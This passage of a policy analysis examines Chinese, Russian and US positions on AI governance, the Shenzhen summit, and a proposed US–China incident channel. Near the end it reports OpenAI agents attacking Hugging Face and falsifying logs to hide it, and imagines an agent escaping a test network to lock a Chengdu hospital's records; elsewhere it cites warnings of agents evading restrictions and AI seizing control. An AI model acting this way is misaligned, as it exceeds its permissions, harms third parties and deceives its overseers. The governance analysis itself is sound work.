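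Trump said China "chose not to" buy American chips because it wanted to develop its own. The Fudan analysis instead cites the American conditions as the reason, but it also reports that Chinese companies made more than 41% of the AI accelerator chips shipped in China in 2025. If Trump was even partly right, an offer to relax the controls would win fewer concessions from Beijing than many in Washington assume.

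### The argument in Chinese terms

Chinese officials argue first from fairness. Wang Yi told Pakistan's foreign minister that WAICO should let every country, especially those in the Global South, benefit equally from AI and avoid an "intelligence divide" (吳 (2026), in *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與 促進AI國際合作全球治理*). Behind this is a serious argument that stopping development now would deny future benefits to countries with too few doctors or teachers, while the United States and China kept the systems they had already built. Governments that put capacity-building first at the UN Dialogue are likely to find this persuasive.

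The argument about the right to develop is weaker against limits that apply only to frontier models. A health ministry in Laos mostly needs cheap, reliable models, and many of those already exist. A cap on the largest training runs would leave them in use, although it would delay better ones and might keep prices higher. The cap would restrict China's right to develop more than that of any other country except the United States.

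Guo called the UN the "main channel" for global AI governance, but not the only legitimate one. That stronger claim would have been hard to reconcile with China's direct negotiations with Washington and its recent founding of WAICO. The principle behind his claim is reasonable, because AI can harm people in every country and nobody elected three American executives to decide how fast it should advance. China also has an interest in favouring the UN, where it was in the majority on the UN Panel and the United States was almost alone.

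The UN's AI bodies cannot impose rules, and two governments could agree on the pace of frontier development without the other 191 members. Insisting on the UN therefore tends to delay any limit on that development, whether or not Beijing intends this.

Beijing's best argument is that Americans use the language of safety to contain China, and it can cite Amodei's essay as evidence. He called for a slowdown, but he also warned that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger" and wanted to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to the Associated Press report in Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The day after the essay appeared, Trump played down the calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Such remarks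 make it hard to persuade China that a limit would protect everyone.

Chinese ministries had been making the same complaint for months. In July Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said China opposed ideological lines and technological blockades in AI, in response to Western reports that China was using its Shanghai conference to win over the Global South (Global Times' *China opposes drawing ideological lines, imposing technological blockades in AI development* (2026)). In September US security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting the capabilities of American models. The Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and said the United States was trying to monopolise the AI industry.

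The containment argument is a strong objection to a slowdown combined with permanent chip controls, which would leave China behind indefinitely, but a much weaker one to a limit that bound both countries and came with some relief from the controls. Amodei himself wrote that pacing AI globally would require cooperation with China. His warning could be self-interested and still be true, and Guo conceded a good part of Amodei's concern by talking about AI "getting out of control".

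Beijing may also feel less urgency because it sees the AI race differently. According to iXBT, the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan argues that Washington sees a winner-take-all contest, while Beijing expects Chinese industry to catch up quickly even if the Americans get there first, as it did with electric cars and smartphones. Yang Qiang, a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, made the same point in January about the internet, which began in the United States before Chinese companies took the lead in consumer apps. A government that expects to recover quickly from a narrow loss has little reason to stop the race. But it would also give up less by accepting a limit at the frontier than a government that expects the winner to take everything.

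### Rules at home

China regulates AI more heavily than the US federal government does, and Guo pointed to China's laws, policies and ethical rules as proof that it takes the risks seriously. The most important binding rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. They make providers responsible for their systems' output, which must respect "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025 a separate rule has required labels on AI-generated content.

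These rules do not cover frontier models that developers keep for internal use. The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and they expressly exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use a model without offering it to that public. They also set no ceiling on compute. A laboratory could therefore train a far more powerful model than any on the market, and use it for its own research, without falling under the Measures. The Council of Europe convention has a similar gap.

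China's guidance on the more extreme risks is softer. Chinese authorities published the third edition of their AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, the same day as Guo's "fear-mongering" reply. Guo said it updated the classification of risks and recommended technical and administrative measures against them. The first edition, from September 2024, warned that a future AI system might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. Western researchers whom Kratsios accuses of an ideological fixation have given similar warnings. Neither of the first two editions had the force of law.

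China's domestic record shows that Beijing can make AI companies seek approval before they release a product, which Washington mostly can't. If Beijing ever agreed to a limit, it would already have some of the administrative systems needed to apply it. The record is weaker evidence of whether Beijing would agree, because many of the rules protect the Communist Party's control of information, which the party would want whatever it thought about runaway AI.

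### Is Beijing sincere?

Some observers think China wants to reduce AI risks as an end in itself, and statements by Chinese scientists and officials are good evidence for this view. In March 2024 senior Chinese researchers, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, met Yoshua Bengio and other foreign scientists in Beijing and signed a statement calling for red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that nobody can press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes are under control. More recently, the head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, according to the Associated Press. He has little obvious reason to invent a danger that might slow down China's industry.

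These statements can be ambiguous because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. An official who uses it about AI may mean loss of control, foreign espionage, political unrest or all three. The scientists made their meaning clear, but they don't make policy.

Sincere concern would explain why China backed the *International AI Safety Report*, agreed to the incident channel and keeps raising human control with Trump. In July a Chinese state research academy also invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for testing large models, according to Tanner and colleagues. Concern alone doesn't explain why none of Beijing's proposals contains a concrete limit. If Chinese leaders feared losing control of frontier AI as much as the 2024 framework suggests, one would expect them to name a capability at which development should stop, or at least to include safety testing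 in WAICO's first programme.

Sceptics answer that China wants influence and also wants to slow the AI leader. The evidence for the first motive is much stronger. A desire for influence explains WAICO's emphasis on training and technology, its headquarters in Shanghai and the timing of the 2025 plan. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that Xi's November message would probably appeal to much of the Global South and sharpen the contrast with Washington's technology strategy. But a desire for influence does not explain well the framework's warnings about AI seizing power, which are unlikely to win many customers for Chinese models.

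The events of September fit badly with the idea, shared by Dodge and Hochberg, that China wants to slow the Americans down. The heads of three leading US companies had just said that AI should slow down, and Beijing attacked the proposal. A government that mainly wanted to hold the Americans back could have praised the proposal or kept quiet. Perhaps Beijing feared that the slowdown would reach Chinese companies too, or objected to the accompanying chip restrictions, but it still gave up an easy chance to encourage its rival to slow down.

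Beijing is most likely worried about advanced AI but unwilling to fall further behind by acting on that worry. It supports measures that reduce the risk without weakening its position, such as warning lines and shared tests, and seeks diplomatic credit for them. Washington behaves much the same, with less enthusiasm for the UN. A step that required some sacrifice from China would be better evidence of sincerity. Beijing could extend its filing and assessment rules to powerful models that companies use only internally, which wouldn't need anyone else's agreement.

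## Russia's case for national control of AI

Russia voted with China on the UN Panel, but President Vladimir Putin bases his own argument on national control. He thinks Russia should build the models its people use and decide for itself how they may behave. He made this case at length in a speech on 26 November 2026, a week after meeting Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. He was speaking at AI Journey, the annual conference that the state-controlled bank Sber holds in Moscow. Press reports of the speech include several warnings about AI but no proposal for an international limit.

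### The Moscow speech

Putin's central demand, which he repeated, was that Russia set the safety, quality and behaviour requirements for its own foundation models, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026). The state news agency TASS quotes him as saying that Russia is "betting on sovereign foundation models", meaning models developed in Russia. He also proposed updating the national AI strategy, extending it to 2036 and adding a national action plan. Expert's *Владимир Путин предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ до 2036 года* reported that a commission he created in February will prepare both documents.

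Putin wanted firmer rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. He said Russia should define "the steps they cannot take without human oversight and participation", and that agents were becoming more cunning and already trying to get round restrictions (TASS's *AI boundaries without human oversight must be clearly defined*). This resembles Xi's phrase about human control, and a list of such steps would be more precise than anything Beijing has offered. But Putin hasn't supplied one, and he was proposing domestic rules.

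Putin also told officials to protect citizens and infrastructure without "excessive bans" or attempts to block technologies, which he called "simply impossible". He was talking about policy inside Russia, so the remark does not show that he would reject a treaty. He made a similar remark about employees who use chatbots at work without permission. A ban on that would be hard to enforce, but a government could find a very large training run much more easily than a chatbot on an office computer.

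In September 2017, Putin told students that whoever led in AI would be the ruler of the world. He added that a monopoly would be highly undesirable and that Russia would share its knowledge, according to the Serbian newspaper Dnevnik's *Путин: Ко овлада вештачком интелигенцијом биће владар света*. In Moscow he revised the remark, saying that the situation had "changed dramatically" since then, according to Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026). He now thinks that owning the latest AI doesn't guarantee superiority, and that a country has to reorganise its management, industry and public services around the technology.

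This view is convenient for a country well behind at the frontier, but it is also reasonable. Countries gained a great deal from electricity without inventing the dynamo. If Putin believes it, a cap on frontier training should worry him less than it would have in 2017, because he would expect the winner of the race to gain less. He still wants Russia to make its own foundation models, mostly for reasons other than global dominance.

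### Dependence as the main danger

After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies cut off exports of advanced chips, and companies including Microsoft, SAP and Nvidia suspended sales or left. Speaking in Moscow, Putin recalled that "our partners simply left" and said Russia must not face another situation in which "someone presses a button and everything stops working". He thought it just as dangerous that foreign software might secretly serve someone else's interests. He also argued that a model trained on foreign values passes them on to millions of users without their noticing.

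Putin's policies follow from these fears. At a Kremlin meeting in April 2026, he called for Russian developers to handle every stage of building and training foundation models without foreign algorithm libraries, according to www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026). In September he ordered the government to organise central collection of training data. He wants phones in Russia to offer a choice of AI apps, including Russian ones, rather than a single preinstalled foreign app (Interfax's *Путин потребовал обеспечить россиянам выбор между отечественными и иностранными ИИ-агентами*). He hasn't proposed shutting out foreign models.

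Putin would probably see outside oversight of AI as another form of foreign control. In November 2025 he said that Russian specialists must fully control the development of domestic AI systems at every stage, including checks on the final product, according to Sputnik Uzbekistan's *Путин: Будем выстраивать с нашими партнерами совместный контур в сфере ИИ* (2025). Taken literally, that rules out giving any foreign body the power to approve or reject a Russian model.

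The argument is weaker against inspectors who only observe, because counting the chips in a data centre doesn't let them switch it off, whereas a supplier can withdraw its software. Russia also accepted American inspectors at its nuclear bases for years under New START, the arms treaty that expired in February 2026.

Moscow would have a better reason to object, though it might not want to give it in public. An accurate count of Russia's advanced chips would show how many had got past the export controls, and US investigators might use the serial numbers to trace the middlemen. Russia would probably want protection against this before it let inspectors in, such as an amnesty for chips already in the country.

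### How far behind Russia is

At his press conference in Shenzhen, Putin claimed that Russia had "global advantages" in AI, naming its energy supply and home-grown technology, according to Vesti's *Россия обладает большими преимуществами для развития ИИ, заявил Путин*. Energy is a real advantage because data centres use a great deal of power, and in Moscow Putin ordered the development of large and small nuclear plants for AI. But electricity is of little use for training without advanced chips. Okolo (2026), in *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building*, describes Russia as facing "severe technological constraints".

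Public figures for Russia's computing power are incomplete. The country's best-known AI supercomputer, Chervonenkis, belongs to the internet company Yandex and ranked 19th in the world on the TOP500 list in November 2021. It had 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips, each capable of at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Biden's old executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training runs. If training used 40% of the machine's capacity, a run of that size would take about 16 years. Russian companies have surely added chips since 2021, but finishing the run in three months would take more than 60 machines of this size.

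Some Russian companies train their own models, as Sber does with its GigaChat series. Others build on foreign models. In 2025, T-Bank built T-Pro 2.0 on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba can't switch off a copy that is already running in Moscow, but T-Bank would still need Alibaba for a better base model, and the copy comes with whatever values its Chinese developers trained into it.

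Putin was less optimistic about frontier AI in Moscow than he had been in Shenzhen. He said that the most advanced models were increasingly expensive, that overcoming the barriers required huge new investments, and that commercial success was "most likely not guaranteed", which created risks for the banks that lend to such projects. He has good reason to concentrate on using AI widely, because the four largest US AI companies planned to spend more on infrastructure in 2026 than Russia's entire federal budget.

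### Partners at the UN and in BRICS

Russia uses diplomacy to seek partners who won't cut it off. Okolo reports that Russia has formal agreements with China on AI cooperation and set up the BRICS AI Alliance Network, which covers 14 countries. BRICS is a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China. In July 2025 its leaders adopted a statement that put the UN at the centre of AI governance. Russia is also a founding member of WAICO, whose promise not to place unnecessary constraints on members suits Putin's position.

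Russia has been selective about where in the UN it wants to discuss AI. It supported the UN Panel, which can't make rules. But when the Security Council, which can impose binding measures, held its first meeting on AI in July 2023, Russia's deputy ambassador questioned whether the subject belonged there.

Putin is open to common rules on AI. In November 2025 he proposed that Russia and its partners in BRICS, the Eurasian Economic Union and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation align their laws on AI adoption. A year later he told Asian and Pacific leaders that Russia would share its expertise on terms that guaranteed sovereignty and data safety, according to Vedomosti's *Что Путин заявил на саммите АТЭС в Шэньчжэне* (2026). He seems less concerned about having shared rules than about which governments write them and what those governments could later withhold. But these proposals all aim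 to spread AI, so they don't show whether he would accept limits on it, even from friendly governments.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Putin, Trump and Xi held the first three-way meeting of their countries' leaders on 19 November 2026, talking for about an hour and a half at a state villa in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific summit. Trump's stated goal was denuclearisation (Lotz, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, 2026). The three leaders issued a declaration with four points, which appear in full in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

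1. The three countries committed themselves to reforming the UN so that it can respond better to global challenges.
2. They plan to increase the production and supply of refined petroleum products.
3. The leaders called state consent and the immunity of state officials paramount, and agreed that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction.
4. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

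The declaration doesn't mention AI or the wars in Ukraine and Iran, and it sets no timetable for the nuclear dialogue. Putin told reporters afterwards that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. In the terms used for AI agreements, it is a vague political commitment.

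Putin said that AI did come up at the meeting. The Russian agency Prime headlined its story *Лидеры России, Китая и США договорились о безопасности использования ИИ* (2026), or "The leaders of Russia, China and the US agreed on the safe use of AI". Putin's own statement was weaker. He told reporters that everyone had broadly agreed that some uses of AI needed attention so that they didn't threaten security, but he didn't name the uses. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails were good, but he was describing a conversation between the two of them.

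The silence on AI is only weak evidence that the three leaders disagree about it. Ruby Osman of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, said Beijing's priority was to steer the meeting away from specifics (Kurtenbach, Leung and Madhani, 2026, *Takeaways from the historic summit among Trump, Xi and Putin*). Such a meeting would have produced little on AI even if the leaders agreed about it. The nuclear paragraph is more discouraging, because the three leaders promised only to talk even though Washington and Moscow have negotiated over nuclear weapons since the 1960s.

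The paragraph on the court may bear on AI more than the leaders intended, because it records that all three governments dislike international bodies with power over states that haven't consented to it. This principle doesn't rule out an AI treaty, since states would join by consent. But it would count against an AI authority that claimed jurisdiction over countries outside the treaty, including Russia if it didn't join.

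Follow-up is uncertain. Putin said the leaders had not agreed to meet regularly in this format (Fakti.bg's *Putin Calls Meeting with Trump and Xi Productive and Makes Important Admission*), while China's foreign minister promised working-level coordination. Putin also said agreements that weren't fully carried out were better than none (Life.ru's *«Настраивает на позитивный лад»*). That may be true of a promise to hold talks, but it is a poor standard for a cap on frontier training.

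### Does an agreement need Russia?

A treaty on military AI would need Russia's participation, but a cap on training frontier models could start without it. Russia could still hinder a cap by blocking consensus, using its UN Security Council veto, or hosting developers who wanted to escape the limits.

The first matters only if the talks take place in a body that decides by consensus. One such body is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN forum on autonomous weapons, where Russia has long resisted new binding rules. Governments can leave such a forum, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in the 1990s when they gave up on the CCW and wrote their own treaty, though the United States, China and Russia all stayed out of it. A deal between Washington and Beijing wouldn't have to go through a consensus body.

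Russia's veto in the Security Council is a more serious obstacle, and Moscow has used it to block monitoring as well as punishment. In March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that tracked violations of UN sanctions on North Korea, which ended the panel's work. But the United States and China have vetoes too, so the Council could never punish either of them for breaking an AI agreement. Russia's veto would matter when both wanted to act against Russia or a third country, and they could still use their own sanctions and chip controls then.

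As for hosting, Putin has advertised Russia as a good partner for countries that want to develop AI, and Russia has land and electricity to offer. A company fleeing a cap on training would also need tens of thousands of advanced chips. American and Chinese firms design almost all of them, so the two governments could block most exports if both kept to the deal. Smugglers have brought Western chips into Russia despite the sanctions, though apparently not enough for a frontier training run. Running a stolen copy of a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, and a cap on training would do little to prevent it.

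Russia could matter more with time. The newspaper Vzglyad reports that Putin, in his Moscow speech, called wider access perhaps the most important trend in AI, because simple models can increasingly do what only advanced systems could do before. If dangerous capabilities spread in the same way, a cap that covered only the two largest developers would protect less each year. The United States and China could begin without Russia and leave room for it to join. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly entered into force in 1970 without two nuclear powers, France and China, which joined in 1992.

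## The case for a narrow US–China deal

Some analysts think the United States and China could agree on a few AI risks without settling which of them leads in AI. Both governments would lose from a serious accident, from terrorists using AI to build a weapon, or from a machine starting a war, and these analysts think neither would have to slow its own companies to guard against these risks. The two governments have moved slowly in this direction since 2024, and much of what they have reportedly agreed has been described only in remarks to journalists.

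### Who makes the case

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argued for a narrow deal just before Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) proposes limiting talks to the most extreme risks, starting with how to test models for them. The two sides could compare how they organise red teams, the groups that try to make a model misbehave before its release, while withholding the prompts that get a model to disclose sensitive data and any specialist knowledge of fields such as biology. Singer rejects trading chips for safety promises and considers a broad truce in AI competition neither realistic nor desirable.

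He is more hopeful than he would have been in 2024 because Chinese researchers now measure the same dangers. Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, said its results were similar to Anthropic's. This is one person's comparison, but it comes from a company whose chief executive wants to keep advanced chips out of China.

In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Kevin Werbach (2025), who teaches business ethics at the Wharton School, compares frontier AI safety to the prevention of accidental nuclear escalation during the Cold War. Washington and Moscow could cooperate on that because both thought a launch by mistake would be a disaster. In his view, the US and China have a similar shared interest today, since neither government wants its AI systems to do things their makers never intended. But he concedes that many dangerous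 uses of AI also have military or intelligence value, and that neither side is likely to give those up. His parallel therefore supports a deal on accidents much better than one on deliberate attacks.

Some on the American right also support a deal. Cole Salvador of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded, called for agreements by September on keeping dangerous AI from spreading and on standards for acceptable use in *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026). He cites a poll in which 77% of respondents supported a deal with China to stop terrorists using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, while 9% opposed it. The question included no drawbacks, so the result mainly shows that Trump could sign something with Beijing without outraging voters. Salvador also wrote that Trump was right to seek to stop "any advanced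 AI development abroad" that could threaten Americans. That would limit China's AI development, which is a much bigger demand than the others in his article.

Chinese scholars have made a similar case. One from Tsinghua University, quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue*, called a sweeping framework unrealistic and preferred narrow topics on which the two countries clearly share a risk. Her examples were technical exchanges on testing, joint exercises, common terminology and a way to communicate about incidents. It is encouraging that analysts in both capitals have arrived at nearly the same short list, although none of them can make commitments for their government.

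### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi met at Woodside in California. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the US delegation, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). A Foreign Ministry department for North America led the Chinese delegation. Singer says the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* is kinder about Beijing's motives, saying China treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had with climate talks. The governments published separate accounts and no joint text. Sandia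 National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the results of this period "modest".

The most specific result came in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government only included the point in its own written account of the meeting, so "affirmed", the verb in Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, is more accurate than Werbach's description of a signed agreement. The affirmation is a political commitment about one use of AI, and neither side has to show how it is complying. The Geneva channel ended when the administration changed in Washington. Official talks stopped for more than two years, which Xiao (2026) complained about in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual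 Distrust*.

After the Beijing summit of May 2026, Salvador quotes Trump as saying that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Bessent as suggesting a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. A few days later, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed only that the leaders had agreed their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

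Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, began the AI dialogue in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade talks (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). Triolo, a technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, had expected them to try to agree on basic terms, such as a definition of a frontier model, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own text at the end. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

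| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to set up a communication channel | Agreement to set up a communication channel |

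The texts match on substance, though the White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the term SI, while the Chinese text kept AI throughout. Neither passage contains the definition that Triolo hoped for. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at the time that it was also unclear which incidents would trigger the channel or what each side would have to disclose. China's Commerce Ministry later gave the end of November as the deadline for the next exchange, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

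Salvador had wanted agreements that officials could carry out, and the September outcome fell short of that standard. It consisted of a promise of more talks and a plan for a communication channel that nobody had built yet. Trump had lowered expectations beforehand by posting that he and China both wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)).

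Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These were prepared remarks, so a written text exists, but only from the American side. Less than a week later, the incident channel was still not working. Senior officials were mostly contacting each other directly, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

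The boldest reported US–China understanding is also the least documented. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen the day before on human involvement in military decisions. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover little more than the order to go to war, and no written statement settles which he meant.

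Even the broader version does not define involvement, so a commander with ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation would count as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, supports the understanding but told VOA that officers under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more decisions than the Lima statement, but the Lima statement is at least in writing and concerns a decision that everyone can identify.

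The same day, Trump told reporters that super intelligence might be "too super", and that he and Xi would therefore do "some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no details. The remark is hard to reconcile with his attack on AI regulation in Shenzhen a day earlier. Perhaps he objects only to multilateral rules, since he stressed that the guardrails would be bilateral. He may also just have been improvising.

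It is unconfirmed whether the exchange due in November took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the two presidents did discuss AI there, so the governments could count that conversation as the exchange. Neither appears to have announced a formal session with technical staff. The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News he would meet Xi there, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The United States had already cut back the summit's agenda by July. Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026) reported that the United States was presenting the event as a setting for the two leaders. A short written text on guardrails or military decisions would be real progress, but neither government has promised one.

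### What a working incident channel needs

The two governments could use a warning line only for incidents they knew about. Triolo told VOA that both would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. Whether the channel survived tense periods would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

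Chan, the Brookings researcher, thinks the two sides would probably focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose an AI agent escapes one night from an American company's closed test network. It collects passwords on the open internet, enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu and locks the patient records. By morning, doctors can't open scans, and ambulances are taking patients elsewhere.

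Washington can't warn Beijing about an AI incident until the company involved discovers it and tells someone, which could take time. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents ended on 13 July 2026, but OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the company's discovery to 20 July. The agents had also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. American reporting rules would not necessarily shorten such delays. A California law in force since January 2026 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both periods start only when the company discovers the problem.

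The hospital would report the attack sooner, because Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give network operators between one and four hours to report a serious cyber incident. Beijing would therefore probably know that it was under attack well before Washington knew that an American agent was responsible. A channel that carried only voluntary warnings would be useless during that gap. The channel would also have to let each government ask questions, and require the other to check with its own companies and answer within hours.

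The two countries would need a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo's likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in the other country. The Chengdu case would meet that standard as soon as the agent logs in. It might not meet Chan's standard of serious physical or economic harm until the records are locked. A low threshold would give earlier warning but also produce many alerts about trivial intrusions, and companies would strongly dislike it. One solution would be to have two levels. Technical staff would exchange notices about any cross-border intrusion by an AI agent, and ministers would be told if it affects a hospital, power grid or bank. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would add a third level for incidents involving nuclear command systems, which the two leaders should hear about quickly.

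Bessent and He Lifeng run the dialogue as part of their trade talks. Both have direct access to their presidents, and this avoids the mismatch in Geneva, where the delegations had come to discuss different things. But a treasury secretary isn't the person to work out which servers an agent is using in an emergency. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Triolo suggests using existing AI safety institutions or new regulators.

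A crisis channel also helps only if someone answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Engineers who speak every week might find it easier to keep talking in a crisis than ministers who speak only when something has gone wrong. Tying the channel to trade talks makes keeping contact going harder, because a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt it.

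In the Chengdu case, the hospital would need to know which addresses and passwords the agent was using, when the attack began and how to block it. It wouldn't need the model's weights or details of how the company trained it. Information about the flaw in the hospital's software would be harder to share. If the agent had found a previously unknown flaw, the hospital would need to know about it, but American intelligence might want to keep it secret for its own use. China's intelligence services could also exploit the flaw elsewhere before a fix was available. The two governments would have to agree in advance that fixing the hospital's software comes first, and one or both may be unwilling to do so.

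Beijing would still have to believe that the incident was an accident. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that countries that already distrust each other could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation. A government that had attacked on purpose could also use the channel to claim that an agent had escaped. Sharing technical information on how to stop the agent would help, because an attacker has little reason to provide it. This wouldn't prove that the incident was an accident, but it might be enough to stop China from retaliating that day.

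The channel works less well when nobody knows who is running the model. If a criminal in a third country downloads a Chinese model and uses it to attack a hospital in Ohio, the model's developer may never find out. Beijing would then have nothing to report and could at most help investigate.

### Keeping models from terrorists

In May, Bessent suggested that the US and China keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The idea has appeal because neither government wants a small group to be able to make a biological weapon. But it would restrict AI companies more than anything else on the narrow agenda, because it depends on how they release their models.

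A company that runs its model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, but it loses that control if it publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then copy them and remove the safeguards. Werbach notes that DeepSeek has committed to open release, and that large Chinese firms including Alibaba had also moved towards publishing their best models. A promise to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists would therefore require China to stop some of its companies from publishing models above a certain level of capability. American firms that publish such models would have to stop too, but open models are a larger part of what China offers other countries. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists open-source models among the issues the two governments have to settle.

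The exchange on testing could make such a restriction more targeted. If both sides used similar tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, they could agree that developers would not publish a model that failed until they had fixed the problem. Each side could still build the model, so the deal would remain narrow, though only just. A company that earns its reputation by publishing its best work would regard the restriction as a serious constraint.

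Governments would also disagree about who counts as non-state. Files leaked in 2024 from the Chinese company i-Soon showed that Chinese security agencies buy hacking services from private contractors. The United States also pays private firms for cyber tools. Both governments would probably exempt anyone working for them, so the agreement would apply mainly to people both already want to arrest.

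### Is this as far as relations can go?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work at the National Security Council, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate, VOA reports. He reasons that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this competition complicates any talks on cooperation. He still thinks the dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure.

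Events since then mostly support him. The Shenzhen understanding and the promise of joint guardrails go a little further than the two sides did in September, but so far neither has required either side to give anything up. The latest US chip restrictions took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). In the same report, Kuo Yu-jen of Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University said the year's summits had served Xi's aim to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". If he is right, an open-ended AI dialogue would suit Beijing whether or not it reduced risk.

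Supporters can reply that arms control also began with modest steps. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link. In August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. A 1971 agreement required each side to notify the other at once of certain nuclear accidents, and in 1972 the two countries accepted the first limits on their missiles.

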